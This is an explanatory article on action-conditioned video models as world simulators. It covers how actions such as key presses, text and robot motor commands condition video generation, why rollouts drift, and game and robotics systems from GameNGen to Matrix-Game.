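# Action-conditioned video generation as world modelling: from game controls to actions written in language

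## What an action-conditioned video model is and how it works

A world model predicts how an environment will change, given its past and an action. An action-conditioned video model is a world model that predicts video frames, and its inputs include an action for each short stretch of time, such as a key press or a movement of a robot's arm. When a person presses a key, the model generates a fraction of a second of video in which the camera or a character moves accordingly. The person looks at the result and presses another key. This doesn't require a game engine or a physics simulation, although some builders add one. Roboticists also want such models. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys their use for planning a robot's movements, evaluating the program that controls it and producing extra training data.

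### The task

Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DriftWorld*, state the job as drawing the coming frames from a probability distribution:

p(oₜ₊₁, …, oₜ₊ₕ | oₜ₋ₖ, …, oₜ, aₜ, …, aₜ₊ₕ₋₁)

The model is given the terms to the right of the bar, which are the last few frames (o) and one action (a) for each future time step. It predicts a distribution because the past frames and the actions seldom fully determine what comes next. For example, the action of opening a door does not determine what is in a room that the camera has never shown. To generate more than h steps, the model takes the frames it has just generated as the new past and repeats the procedure. The resulting sequence is called a rollout.

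An ordinary text-to-video model takes a single prompt and generates all the frames of a clip together, so the end of the clip influences its beginning. This works for a film, but in an interactive world the later actions haven't been chosen when the early frames appear. Each stretch of video from an action-conditioned model can therefore depend only on what came before it.

The text has to follow the same rule. In *Mix Forcing*, Gao, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) point out that a single prompt for the whole video makes early frames depend on later events, such as rain at the end. Their model therefore generates the video in chunks, which are short runs of frames generated together, and gives each chunk a standing description of the scene plus a local prompt for what is happening now. A user can type a new instruction halfway through, and only the chunks after it change.

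### Where the idea comes from

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) made the term "world model" popular in modern machine learning with their paper *World Models*, which credits Schmidhuber's 1990 papers with the basic scheme. A survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), also titled *World Models*, describes that early scheme as a control system with an extra module that learned to predict future inputs from earlier inputs and actions.

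Ha and Schmidhuber's 2018 system had three parts. An encoder compressed each frame of a video game into a short list of numbers, 64 of them for the shooter *Doom*. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from one time step to the next, estimated the probability of the next list given the current list, the memory and the action. A controller with 1,088 parameters picked the action. The first two parts learned from 10,000 episodes of random play. The controller then practised dodging fireballs entirely inside the network's predictions. In the real *Doom*, it survived about 1,100 time steps on average, above the 750 needed to count as solving the task.

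Current systems still compress video, predict what comes next given an action, and decode the prediction. The predictor has changed most, and is now usually a large video generator already trained on a great deal of ordinary footage.

### One step of generation

Raw video is too large to predict pixel by pixel, so an autoencoder (a pair of networks, one to compress and one to restore) first turns frames into latents, which are smaller grids of numbers. In *Matrix-Game 4.0* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), one latent frame represents four video frames. The main network processes each latent frame as 405 tokens instead of about 1.66 million pixels. Each token is a vector for one patch of the picture.

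The network then has to produce the next latent, and most current systems do this by diffusion or its close relative, flow matching. In training, the engineers mix a clean latent z with random noise ε in some proportion s, between 0 and 1:

zₛ = (1 − s) · ε + s · z

The network receives zₛ, the past and the action, and learns to output the direction z − ε, which points from the noise to the clean latent. The training loss is the squared distance between its output and that direction. Generation starts from pure noise and follows the predicted direction, often in dozens of steps, until a clean latent remains. An older family of models works like a language model, choosing visual tokens one at a time from a fixed vocabulary. *Self Forcing* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes these models' weaker image quality to the lossy conversion of images into tokens.

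Tokens exchange information through attention, an operation in which each token takes in a weighted mixture of the information in other tokens. A mask determines which tokens each token can attend to. In *MiniWorld* (2026), tokens in the same chunk attend to each other, and they can also attend to earlier chunks but not later ones. Most chunk-by-chunk designs are similar. Such a model is autoregressive across chunks, since each chunk depends on the earlier ones, and uses diffusion within each chunk.

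Once the latent is clean, the decoder turns it into frames and the system adds the latent to the history. To avoid reprocessing the whole history for every chunk, the network caches the keys and values, the intermediate results that attention needs. Matrix-Game 4.0 runs its network once more over each finished latent to write these entries. Its cache holds the latest 20 chunks and a few reference frames of places seen before. Twenty chunks are 80 video frames, or about 1.3 seconds of play at 60 frames a second. Zhang and colleagues leave the longer record of the world to a conventional game engine, which also executes the player's actions and gives the video model a crude rendering to paint over. With a single denoising step, the system generates 83 frames a second on one consumer graphics card, and a key press takes 112 milliseconds to affect the display.

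### Getting the action into the network

A pretrained video generator has no input for actions, and engineers have to add one without spoiling what the network already does well. The most common route is adaptive layer normalisation. Each block of the network routinely rescales its features h to a standard range and then applies a scale γ and a shift β. In the adaptive version a small network computes γ and β from the action a and the noise level s:

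h′ = γ(a, s) · norm(h) + β(a, s)

Many video generators already use this pathway for the noise level, so an encoding of the action can join it, as in *MiniWorld*. *Advancing Open-source World Models* (2026) also freezes the main blocks and trains only the added layers, because footage with action labels is rare or synthetic, and training the whole network on it could reduce picture quality.

With cross-attention, the video tokens attend to a separate set of action tokens, much as they attend to the words of a prompt. Another option is to append the action tokens to the video tokens and run self-attention over both. According to *Back to the Features* (2025), this complicates batching and masking, requires more model capacity, and means retraining the whole model. *RynnWorld-Latent* (2026) appends the tokens partly because its base model has no adaptive normalisation to reuse, and it adds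 a second pathway that ties each action to its own frame. Finally, one can draw the action as a picture, such as a moving skeleton or an arrow, and feed in the drawing as a control video.

In *UniAction*, Xue, Li and colleagues (2026) compared three of these routes using the same base model and the same 40,000 clips. They held the first frame and the prompt fixed, varied only the action, and used motion trackers to score how well the generated movement matched it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their own method puts action tokens into self-attention and gives each one a coordinate in the space and time of the video.

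| Kind of action | Drawn as control video | Cross-attention | Tokens with coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force on an object | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.76 |
| Camera keys | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Hand pose | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| Robot pose | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.65 |

The inventors' method scores best, as expected, but a follow-up on a smaller model is more informative. When Xue and colleagues kept the action tokens in self-attention but replaced the video model's own coordinate system with newly learned positions, the robot-pose score fell from 0.70 to 0.07, while the camera score fell only from 0.58 to 0.52. A camera move affects the whole picture, whereas an elbow is in one place, so the network needs its location. The coordinates help only in combination with self-attention. When the researchers kept them but moved the action tokens to cross-attention, the robot-pose score also fell to 0.07. Xue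 and colleagues attribute this to the action and video tokens no longer sharing one system of positions.

A latent frame covers several video frames, so there are usually more actions than latents, and designers have to group the actions. *Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) pools every two actions into one. Coarser grouping weakens control. In *Walk through Paintings* (2026), a study of first-person video for navigation and humanoid robots, replacing one action per frame with a single summary of all the actions lowered a measure of control by 44.8%. In the same study, the noise-level pathway beat cross-attention by 23.6% on control, though only in a simple navigation task with three numbers per action.

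Neither study compares adaptive normalisation to tokens with coordinates, so the best route is still an open question. In *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt nine variants on one base model and used adaptive normalisation in their own system. They also note that its weakness for robots is that a bare list of numbers does not indicate where in each camera's view the movement should appear.

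### Why rollouts drift

Drift is the build-up of errors over a rollout, which makes objects or places change without cause. Colours grow too strong, edges blur or harden, and things lose their shape. The usual explanation is exposure bias, a mismatch between training and use. In the standard training method, teacher forcing, the network learns to predict each chunk of video from the real footage before it. In use, it has real footage only for the opening frames and must then continue from its own slightly faulty output. Because it wasn't trained on such input, it makes larger errors, which become part of the input for later chunks.

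*Clean Forcing* (2026) estimates the cumulative error over K chunks to be on the order of K²ε, where ε is the error of a single chunk. The growth is quadratic because an error in the first chunk can affect all K chunks, an error in the second can affect K − 1, and so on, for a total of ε · K(K + 1)/2. In this worst case, doubling the length of a rollout roughly quadruples the cumulative error.

Huang and colleagues have evidence that using more generation steps lowers video quality. They trained models to generate either three latent frames at a time or just one, and generating one at a time takes more steps for the same clip. On VBench, an automatic benchmark of video quality and match to the prompt, a model trained by teacher forcing scored 83.6 with three frames at a time and 80.3 with one. A model trained by diffusion forcing, a variant that adds random amounts of noise to the frames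 of the training history, dropped from 83.0 to 77.2.

### From a slow model to a fast one

A model for interactive use also has to be fast. Wan2.1, the open text-to-video model that Huang and colleagues started from, takes 103 seconds on a high-end H100 processor to show the first frame of a five-second clip. Their method, Self Forcing, addresses speed and drift in one training stage. It is a form of distillation, in which a fast student network learns to reproduce a slow teacher's output.

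The student begins as a copy of Wan2.1 with four denoising steps and a causal mask, which stops it from using later frames. During training it generates a whole clip chunk by chunk, each from its own earlier chunks and their cache, as it will in use. The frozen teacher then estimates how a noisy copy of the finished clip should change to look more like the teacher's videos. A second network, which trains alongside the student, estimates how the same copy should change to look more like the student's current videos. The difference between the two estimates gives the direction of the student's update. To save memory, the training signal passes only through the last denoising step of each chunk and does not flow back into earlier chunks. A run takes about an hour and a half on 64 processors.

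The student generates 17 frames a second after a 0.69-second wait for the first chunk, and its VBench score of 84.3 matches that of the slow original. The frame-by-frame version also scores 84.3 and shortens the wait to 0.45 seconds, but it generates only 8.9 frames a second. Training on its own outputs keeps the student's quality up but does not explain its speed. CausVid, an earlier student of the same base model, is just as fast, but it trained on noised real histories and scores 81.2. The survey *Accelerating Inference in Diffusion and Flow-Matching Models* (2026) attributes the speed of such systems jointly to the causal structure, the cache and the small number of steps.

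This distillation has two problems. First, the teacher adjusts every frame using later ones, and Gao and colleagues argue that a student without access to later frames will never quite reproduce the teacher's denoising path. They therefore make the large model causal before distilling it, and mix in ordinary whole-clip training to preserve its visual quality. Second, the loss in Self Forcing compares rollouts with what the teacher would generate, and this version uses no video data. If the teacher predicts an action's effect wrongly, nothing in this procedure would correct the error.

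Self Forcing does not eliminate drift either. Huang and colleagues still saw quality decline in videos much longer than those in training, and *Rolling Forcing* (2025) describes the errors beyond the training length as severe. According to *Trajectory Forcing* (2026), colour shift and blur persist even without a mismatch between training and use, so exposure bias cannot be the only cause. Progress has still been fast, and by October 2026 Gao and colleagues could show a continuous one-hour rollout without visible loss of quality, partly because their training adds light noise to half of the histories. However, their score for long runs measures image quality and would not detect a door that had moved. As evidence that the scene stays consistent, they give an example in which a waterfall and some red foliage are still there when the camera turns back.

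### Plausible futures and correct ones

A simulator must produce a different future for each action from the same starting point, and each must be what that action would really have caused, whereas a film needs only one future that looks right. When chance plays a part, the model must give each possible outcome the right probability.

A model can produce good-looking pictures and still ignore the action. Lu and colleagues describe models that predict little change from the current frame whatever the robot does, a prediction that is mostly right when most of the scene stands still. To counter this, they train their model to move its predictions away from a copy of the current frame. In the humanoid experiment of *Walk through Paintings*, the scores for visual quality hardly changed while control fell by almost half, so a test of picture quality alone would have missed the problem.

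A model may also respond to actions and still get the consequences wrong. Ha and Schmidhuber's *Doom* model had a setting for randomness, and at its lowest value the monsters never fired a fireball, whatever the controller did. A controller trained in that simulation survived 2,086 of a possible 2,100 time steps in it, but only 193 in the real game, slightly worse than random play. More randomness made the simulation harder, and the best controller trained that way survived 918 steps in the simulation and 1,092 in the real game.

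Part of the difficulty is the data. A recording shows only what followed the action someone took, not what would have followed other actions from the same instant. Researchers who want to check a model against the true alternatives have to create them. Chen and colleagues do this by replaying different actions from the same initial state in a conventional robot simulator. Hou and colleagues accordingly count a generator of plausible video as a world model only if it captures how the future changes with the action.

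### Four kinds of action

Researchers have used four kinds of action for a in the formula. A key press selects one command from a short list, such as the eight camera keys in Xue and colleagues' experiments. A motor command is a vector of continuous numbers that moves a body. For the two-armed robots of Chen and colleagues, it has 20 entries per time step, covering the movement and rotation of each arm and the opening of its gripper. A latent action is a code for what changed between frames, which a separate network infers from video without action labels. *Olaf-World* (2026) trains on such codes, then fits a small adapter that translates an environment's real controls into them. A written action is a phrase in ordinary language, like the local prompts in Gao and colleagues' model. Hou and colleagues count both written phrases and motor commands as actions.

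The choice of input determines the action space, the set of all actions that the model can accept. Eight keys allow eight commands and their combinations, while a text box accepts any sentence, including many whose effects never appear in the training video.

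## The view that a video model driven by game controls is already a simulator

The simplest way to give a video model an action is through game controls. The model learns how the screen changes when a player presses a key. Some researchers argue that a model that predicts the screen well while a person is at the controls must have learned how the game's world works, because it could not predict accurately otherwise.

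### From prediction to simulation

The best-known statement of this view is OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024), the technical report on Sora, a model that generated up to a minute of video from a text prompt. Sora was not built with any explicit representation of three-dimensional space or lasting objects, yet in its videos people and scenery moved consistently as the camera turned, a painter's strokes stayed on the canvas, and a man eating a burger left bite marks. OpenAI called these abilities "purely phenomena of scale" and concluded that further scaling was a promising path to "highly-capable simulators of the physical and digital world". OpenAI added on Sora's product page that models able to understand and simulate the real world would be an important milestone towards artificial general intelligence.

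The argument for this view starts from the fact that a frame shows only part of a world. To predict what comes next, a model needs some stand-in for what the frame leaves out, such as how much ammunition the player has left, and for the rules that change it. Shortcuts may be enough for a few situations, but the more situations a model gets right, the fewer shortcuts could explain its success.

*Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines* (Valevski, Leviathan and colleagues, 2024) defines the task for a game. An environment has hidden states S, observations O, a function V that renders states as observations, a set of actions A, and a transition rule p(s | a, s′), which gives the probability of state s after action a in state s′. For *Doom*, S is the program's memory, O is the pixels on the screen, A is the key presses, and p is the game's logic. The video model has no access to S or p and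 learns only to predict frames from earlier frames and actions.

Training should minimize the expected difference between the model's frames and the game's frames under some policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions. If the difference were zero under every policy, no player could tell the network from the game, and it would be odd to deny that the network simulates the game.

The definition also shows where the argument can fail. Valevski and colleagues average the error over the play of one policy, so training doesn't penalize the model for being wrong about things that policy never does. The error also compares only pictures, so a rule of thumb that produces the right picture scores as well as the real rule.

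Sora could not settle whether a video model driven by game controls is a simulator, because nobody could play it. When a prompt mentioned *Minecraft*, a game of building and exploring in a world of blocks, Sora generated both the game world and the player's movements. OpenAI acknowledged that Sora modelled the physics of shattering glass incorrectly and did not always show food changing when someone ate it.

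Since then, developers have confirmed part of OpenAI's forecast. Most now start from a large pretrained video generator, and what it has learned about scenes and motion carries over, but they have had to add the controls themselves. For example, *Pre-Trained Video Generative Models as World Simulators* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attaches a separate action to every frame. *Matrix-Game 3.0* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) classes Sora among offline generation models that do not explicitly handle actions.

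### Why games came first

An action-conditioned model needs video in which each frame is labelled with the action that led to it. Ordinary internet video doesn't have these labels, and adding them by hand would be far too expensive. In a game, software can record them by logging the state of the keyboard every time it draws a frame. *Matrix-game 2.0* (He, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduces a plug-in that does this inside an existing game. It also introduces an automatic system in Unreal Engine, a commercial game engine, where computer-controlled characters walk around and generate labelled video without a human player.

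The set of possible actions is also small. Wang and colleagues describe each frame's action with six yes-or-no entries, which allow at most 64 combinations. With so few actions, each one appears very often in the training data. Valevski and colleagues trained on 70 million examples, so even a key held in one frame out of fifty would appear 1.4 million times, whereas most sentences a person might type would not appear at all.

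For some games, however, Wang and colleagues infer the movement keys in the log afterwards, by comparing the character's change of position with the camera's direction and assigning one of eight directions. The inferred keys record where the character went, which differs from what the player pressed when, for instance, the character is pushing against a wall.

### *Doom* without the game's code

Earlier attempts to replace a game with a network had limited success. GameGAN simulated *Doom* and *Pac-Man* in 2020 with an older type of image generator, but according to Zidan and colleagues, its unstable training made it poorly suited to training agents. Valevski and colleagues presented GameNGen as the first game engine run entirely by a neural model that lets people play a complex game in real time at high quality.

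The GameNGen researchers first trained an agent to play *Doom* by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The rewards included those for hits, kills, items and new areas. The researchers wanted varied footage more than skilled play, so they recorded the agent from its first random moves onwards. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model that generates images from text, they then replaced the words of the prompt with learned tokens for key presses. For each new frame, the network receives its own last 64 frames and the last 64 actions, a little over three seconds of play. To limit drift, the researchers added noise to the past frames in training. Without this, the picture deteriorated within 20 to 30 frames even when the player stood still. GameNGen runs at 20 frames a second on a single TPU, Google's processor for AI.

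Ten people compared 130 short clips of the simulation with clips of the real game. They picked out the real game 58% of the time for clips of 1.6 seconds and 60% for clips of 3.2 seconds, where guessing would give 50%. For three-second clips taken after five to ten minutes of simulated play, they did no better than chance. This is an impressive result for image quality but weaker evidence of simulation, since three seconds is rarely long enough to see whether a killed monster stays dead. Valevski and colleagues, who knew the system's faults, could often identify the real game after playing for a few seconds.

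Zidan and colleagues draw the larger conclusion that consistent enemies, ammunition counts and plausible projectiles all emerge from training on gameplay video, although nobody taught the model the game's rules. Two of GameNGen's smaller experiments support this better than the human ratings do. In the first, the researchers pasted a monster from a late level into a frame from an early one and let the model continue. The monster often fitted into its new surroundings, moved about, shot at the player and did damage. In the second, they varied the amount of training data. With one million examples, the model drew new viewpoints well, but players could not kill monsters. With ten million, detail and consistency improved. Good pictures therefore came before working rules. This fits the idea that a model trained enough on prediction will eventually learn the rules, but it also means that good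 pictures are not evidence that the model has learned them yet.

A model with a three-second memory can keep track of a game for several minutes largely because the information it needs is on the screen. *Doom* displays the player's health and ammunition, and the model carries these numbers from each generated frame to the next. Valevski and colleagues believe that the model infers the player's location from the view, and guesses from the health and ammunition counts whether the enemies in an area are already dead. Increasing the number of past frames the model sees from four to 64 hardly helped, raising PSNR, a measure of closeness to the true frame, only from 22.26 to 22.36 decibels.

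Such guesses can be wrong. If a player keeps shooting at nothing, an enemy may appear, because the agent in the training footage usually fired when enemies were present. Shooting doesn't create enemies in the real game. The network learned that shots and enemies occur together, but it reversed cause and effect.

Training on more varied play can make a model's output worse. Valevski and colleagues trained a second model on purely random key presses, and it predicted the next frame almost as well as the first (24.42 decibels against 25.06). After three seconds of generation, the gap had widened to 16.84 against 19.02. Random play rarely gets far from the starting point, and the random-play model fell furthest behind in areas at a medium distance from that point.

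### Agents that learn inside the model

People watching clips can judge only whether the picture looks right, but training an agent inside the model and then having it play the real game also tests whether actions had the right consequences. Alonso, Jelley and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion for World Modeling*, ran this test with a system called DIAMOND on 26 Atari games, allowing 100,000 real actions per game, or about two hours of play. In each round, the agent plays the real game, the world model trains on everything recorded so far, and the agent then practises only in generated frames before returning to the real game for more data.

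On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human scores 1, DIAMOND's agents averaged 1.46, a record at the time for agents trained entirely inside a world model. They beat the human score in 11 of the 26 games. A few large wins raise the average considerably, and the interquartile mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results, was 0.64. In *Boxing* the agent scored 86.9 to the human's 12.1, but in *Seaquest* it scored 551 to the human's 42,055.

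Small visual details affected how well agents learned to play. Alonso and colleagues compared DIAMOND with IRIS, an earlier world model that encodes frames as tokens from a limited vocabulary. In the game *Asterix*, IRIS showed an enemy in one frame, a reward in the same place in the next, and then an enemy again. The two differ by only a few pixels, but the agent should chase rewards and avoid enemies. DIAMOND displayed them consistently, and its agent scored 3,699, against 854 for the agent trained in IRIS.

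Another comparison, in *Boxing*, shows what the action contributes. When the model generated each frame in a single denoising step, the opponent was blurred because the model averaged all his possible moves. The player's own boxer stayed sharp because the model had been given his action. With several denoising steps, the model generated just one of the opponent's possible moves, and the blur disappeared.

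These Atari scores are the best evidence from this period that a video model can stand in for a game, but the model was regularly corrected with data from real play. If the agent exploits a flaw in the model, the next round of real play will contain the true outcome, and the model can learn from it. Ha and Schmidhuber trained their controller against monsters that never fired, without this kind of correction.

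Alonso and colleagues later trained the same kind of model on *Counter-Strike: Global Offensive*, a three-dimensional shooter. They used no agent and collected no new data, relying on 87 hours of existing recordings of human play on a single map. The result ran at ten frames a second on a consumer graphics card and stayed stable for hundreds of time steps, but it was more likely to go wrong in parts of the map that players seldom visit. Walking up to a wall could leave the player with a different weapon or in a different place, because the model's short memory then held little besides the wall. Players could also jump again while already in the air. Like the enemies that appear after gunfire in *Doom*, this error came from a gap in the footage. People hardly ever pressed the jump key in mid-air, so the model had little chance to learn that the key does nothing there.

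### From one game to any picture

In October 2024, the companies Decart and Etched released Oasis, which let people play in a *Minecraft*-like world that Sora could only show as video. According to DeepLearning.AI's report *No Game Engine Required*, Oasis generates one frame at a time from the user's keystrokes and mouse movements, and has openly available weights. Microsoft later put online an AI version of the shooter *Quake II*, introduced in Microsoft Research's *WHAMM! Real-time world modelling of interactive environments*.

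Oasis worked in real time, but its picture deteriorated badly after several dozen frames and then tended to freeze. This happened in tests by He, Peng and colleagues, who used sequences of 597 frames. They suspect that the freezing is why Oasis slightly outscored their own model on scene consistency and smoothness of motion, since a frozen picture is very consistent.

Google DeepMind announced Genie 2 in December 2024. An earlier Genie had learned to generate two-dimensional worlds from video without action labels. Genie 2 let a user supply a single picture of almost anything and explore it in three dimensions with a keyboard and mouse. Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues (2024) claim in *Genie 2* that the model can simulate "the consequences of taking any action", and give jumping and swimming as examples. The model has to identify what the keys control, so that the arrow keys move a robot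 and not the trees or clouds. Different keys produced different videos from the same starting frame, and parts of a scene that had left the view could reappear unchanged. In one demonstration, the researchers placed SIMA, an agent that follows written instructions by operating a keyboard and mouse, in front of a red door and a blue door and told it to open each one.

The range of worlds was far wider than in *Doom* or *Minecraft*, but the evidence was thinner. Parker-Holder and colleagues show selected examples and give no success rates. Most last 10 to 20 seconds, and the longest about a minute. They come from the full model, and the faster version, which people can play in real time, has lower quality. In one of the outtakes included in the announcement, a ghost appears in a garden while the player does nothing.

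### Carrying *Minecraft*'s keys into other scenes

Genie 2's makers had a large video dataset and did not publish their training recipe. In *GameFactory*, Yu, Qin and colleagues (2025) asked whether a small team could get a similar result using one cheap game. A pretrained video model can already draw a Renaissance palace or a snowy mountain range, and *Minecraft* can supply footage labelled with key presses. But a model fine-tuned on that footage also learns the game's look, so it draws palaces made of blocks.

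They solve this by teaching the model the look and the controls separately. First, they train a LoRA, a small removable set of extra weights, until the model can reproduce *Minecraft*'s style. Next, they freeze all these weights and train a new module that takes keyboard and mouse inputs. Since the LoRA already accounts for the style, the new module can reduce the training error mainly by learning what the actions do. Finally, they remove the LoRA but keep the control module, so the model responds to the controls while generating video in its original style.

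Yu and colleagues tested this by comparing the camera's path in the generated video with a reference path, where a lower error is better. The error was 0.084 in *Minecraft* and 0.100 in open-ended scenes, so most of the control carried over. When they trained style and controls together, the error in open-ended scenes rose to 0.113 and the *Minecraft* look appeared in them. However, the test measures only camera movement, not whether a door opens or a vase breaks. Yu and colleagues list the handling of objects among the problems still to solve, along with long memory and real-time speed.

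Yu and colleagues' training data may be of more lasting interest than their method. Human players press some keys far more than others. In VPT, a well-known collection of human *Minecraft* play, the forward key accounts for 50.11% of key inputs and the backward key for 0.32%. Yu and colleagues instead had a program play for 70 hours with balanced, randomised actions, so that each of seven keys made up between 13% and 16% of the inputs. When a model was trained on the human recordings, the player in its videos stood still if the instruction was to walk backwards and jumped forwards if it was to jump on the spot. The model trained on balanced data showed both actions correctly. This is direct evidence that some of the false rules in these simulators come from players' habits and that better data can remove them, at least for seven keys.

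### The open models of 2025 and 2026

The next models came with published designs and often with downloadable weights. *MineWorld* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, April 2025) presented a *Minecraft* model that works like a language model, with tokens for both the scene and the action. Microsoft released it under the permissive MIT licence. The paper's abstract reports better results than leading diffusion models. *MineWorld*'s full title includes the words "real-time", but *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), the paper on the Dreamer 4 agent, rates the model as slower than real time.

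The Chinese company Skywork AI began its own series with *Matrix-Game* in June 2025 and has improved it quickly. Tencent followed in December with *WorldPlay* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

| Model | Controls | Resolution | Frames per second | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix-Game 2.0 (August 2025) | Keys and mouse | 352 × 640 | 25 on one H100 processor | About a minute |
| WorldPlay (December 2025) | Keys and mouse, also converted to camera positions | 720p | 24 | Tests of 250 frames or more |
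| Matrix-Game 3.0 (April 2026) | Keys and mouse | 720p | Up to 40 on nine processors | About a minute, with memory of earlier views |

Matrix-Game 2.0 is fast because He, Peng and colleagues distilled it with Self Forcing. On a benchmark of *Minecraft* scenes, it scored 0.91 out of 1 for following the keyboard and 0.95 for following the mouse. The benchmark can measure control only in *Minecraft*, so the claim of good control elsewhere rests on example videos. The model has no lasting memory. In unfamiliar scenes, the colours may become garish or the picture may break down if the player walks forward for a long time.

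A longer memory can make the video worse. When He, Peng and colleagues enlarged the cache of recent frames from six latents to nine, visual errors appeared earlier. They suggest that the model relied too heavily on the cache and treated old errors as part of the scene.

Matrix-Game 3.0 handles this more selectively, computing where the camera is pointing and retrieving earlier frames that overlap with the current view. In training, Wang and colleagues add typical generation errors to both the recent and the retrieved frames so that the network learns not to copy such errors. A larger version, with 28 billion parameters, divides the work between two networks. One handles the early, noisy stage of generation and learns the controls from labelled footage. The other refines the details afterwards and has no action input, so it can learn from unlabelled internet video. Matrix-Game 4.0 relies on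 a conventional game engine for the long-term record, which is a retreat from the series' original aim of learning everything from video.

WorldPlay, by Sun and colleagues, gives its model both key presses and camera positions because each has a weakness on its own. Pressing the forward key moves a character a short way in a small room and a long way in a wide valley. This is convenient for players and lets a model learn natural movement in scenes of any size, but it means that a list of key presses doesn't determine where the camera has ended up. The model needs that position to find what it drew there before. Exact camera positions provide this information, but training on them alone was unstable because the scale differs from one video to the next. In WorldPlay, the keys enter through the pathway for the noise level, and the camera positions enter through attention.

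In tests of at least 250 frames, WorldPlay scored 18.9 decibels for closeness to the reference video, and Matrix-Game 2.0 scored 9.6. The gap was about half as large on short clips, where they scored 21.9 and 17.3. Part of the difference may come from the controls, because the tests follow exact camera paths and Matrix-Game 2.0 accepts only keys and mouse movements.

In under two years, playable models went from one level-based shooter at 320 × 240 pixels to many kinds of scene at 720p. Most of the progress has been in speed, picture quality and the stability of places, while the set of actions has hardly grown.

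### What a player cannot express with keys

A key press carries very little information, and a conventional game makes up for this with code. When the player presses "attack", the program determines what the blow hits, usually from the character's position and aim. A video model has to infer the target from the picture. Defenders of keys can fairly reply that a player picks out an object by walking up to it and pointing the mouse at it, and that a long enough series of presses can reach anything in the scene. SIMA's two doors are an example, but the instruction about the red door went to SIMA. The world model received only movements and button presses, so it had to infer which door was meant from where the character was standing. The character's position may not be enough to distinguish between two cups side by side on a table.

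Keys also don't specify how an action is done. The mouse can turn the camera quickly or slowly, but the key for opening a door is either down or up, so the player cannot ease the door open or kick it in unless the designer has provided a key for each. The model fills in the unspecified details from its training data. Another of Genie 2's outtakes is captioned as showing a character that "prefers parkour over snowboarding". The player could press a key to move the character forward but had no key to keep it on the snowboard.

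Most actions have no key. A user can't make Matrix-Game show someone folding a letter or waving to a stranger, even if its underlying video model could draw either well. A designer could add more keys, but each one needs footage in which someone or something pressed it, in enough different situations to separate its effects from players' habits. GameFactory needed 70 hours of specially balanced play for seven keys that only move the character. Games were the natural place to start because they have a short list of actions and a vast number of examples of each, and a keyboard with a key for every verb would lose that advantage.

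Developers disagree about whether these models should accept text input. He, Peng and colleagues removed it from Matrix-Game 2.0, arguing that language biases a model towards linguistic reasoning and away from physical laws, but they did not compare the same model with and without text. Skywork's next version has a text encoder again and trains on captioned clips. In WorldPlay, by Sun and colleagues, users move with keys and type text prompts to trigger events, which have no keys.

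He, Zhang and colleagues use words in a more limited way. Software usually stores a key press as a bare number, which has no meaning for a network pretrained on captions, so the researchers replace each number with a short phrase describing the action and pass it through the video model's own text encoder. The player still chooses from the designer's list, and the words only help the network interpret the choice.

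## The view that a simulator must take continuous physical commands

In a game, the player presses a key and the program turns it into a movement. A robot's controller must be given the movement itself, as motor commands sent many times a second, and the numbers in those commands determine whether the robot grasps a cup or drops it. Roboticists who want to test a robot's behaviour in generated video therefore tend to set a stricter standard than game developers do. They hold that a video model simulates the physical world only if it accepts the commands that a body executes and shows their effects.

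### The case for motor commands

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Most of the Way There*, use the example of an instruction to grasp an object, which can lead to a firm grip, a missed contact or an object that never moves, depending on how the robot carries it out. A model that receives only the instruction can show any of these outcomes in a convincing video. A video of a successful grasp matches the instruction but doesn't show an engineer whether a particular policy closes the gripper too early. The survey *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (2026) likewise argues that conditioning on actions lets researchers compare the consequences of specific candidate actions.

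The benchmark *WorldOracle* (2026) tests models against this standard, using its own recordings of real robots, including their failures. It gives a model the first image and the low-level commands the robot received, then scores whether the model's rollout reproduces what happened to the robot and the objects.

The argument is strong for testing a robot's policy but weaker as a definition of a simulator. Someone choosing a route across town can use a prediction about turning left at the bridge without supplying steering angles. A motor command also covers only the body that executes it, so if another person is in the kitchen, the model still has to predict what that person will do. The phrase "the commands a body executes" is also imprecise, because none of the models below takes motor currents or torques. They take target positions for joints or hands, or a path computed from those positions,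 and a separate controller turns these into currents or torques.

### From eight keys to ten million commands

Suppose a program plays a game for a thousand hours at 20 steps a second and presses one of eight keys at each step. That gives 72 million steps, or an average of 9 million examples of each key. Now suppose a robot arm moves for a thousand hours at 15 steps a second. Each command has seven degrees of freedom, or independent numbers: three for the hand's position, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. If each number has only ten levels, there are 10⁷, or 10 million, possible commands. The arm's 54 million steps would provide about five examples of each, even if they were spread evenly.

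| Action space | Possible commands | Examples of each in 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 8 keys, one at a time | 8 | 9 million |
| 8 keys in any combination | 256 | 281,000 |
| 7 numbers with 10 levels | 10 million | 5 |
| 7 numbers with 3 levels | 2,187 | 25,000 |
| 14 numbers with 3 levels | 4.8 million | 11 |
| 25 numbers with 3 levels | 847 billion | 0.00006 |

Five examples would be far too few if the model had to learn each command separately, as it does with keys, where examples of the jump key provide no evidence about the attack key. But moving a hand 10 centimetres looks much like moving it 11, so an example of one command is evidence about similar commands. If three levels per number are enough for the model to fill in the values between them, a single arm has about 25,000 examples per region of the grid, which is plenty, while two arms have 11 per region. For a humanoid robot with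 25 degrees of freedom, even this coarse grid is almost entirely empty, so the model has to learn what each joint does and combine the effects.

Filling in works well for the arm's own movement, which changes smoothly with the command, but badly at the moment of contact. A millimetre's difference in where a finger stops can determine whether a cup stays standing or is knocked over. The outcome also depends on force, but most of these commands specify only positions. The model has to infer from the picture how heavy the cup is and how well the gripper holds it.

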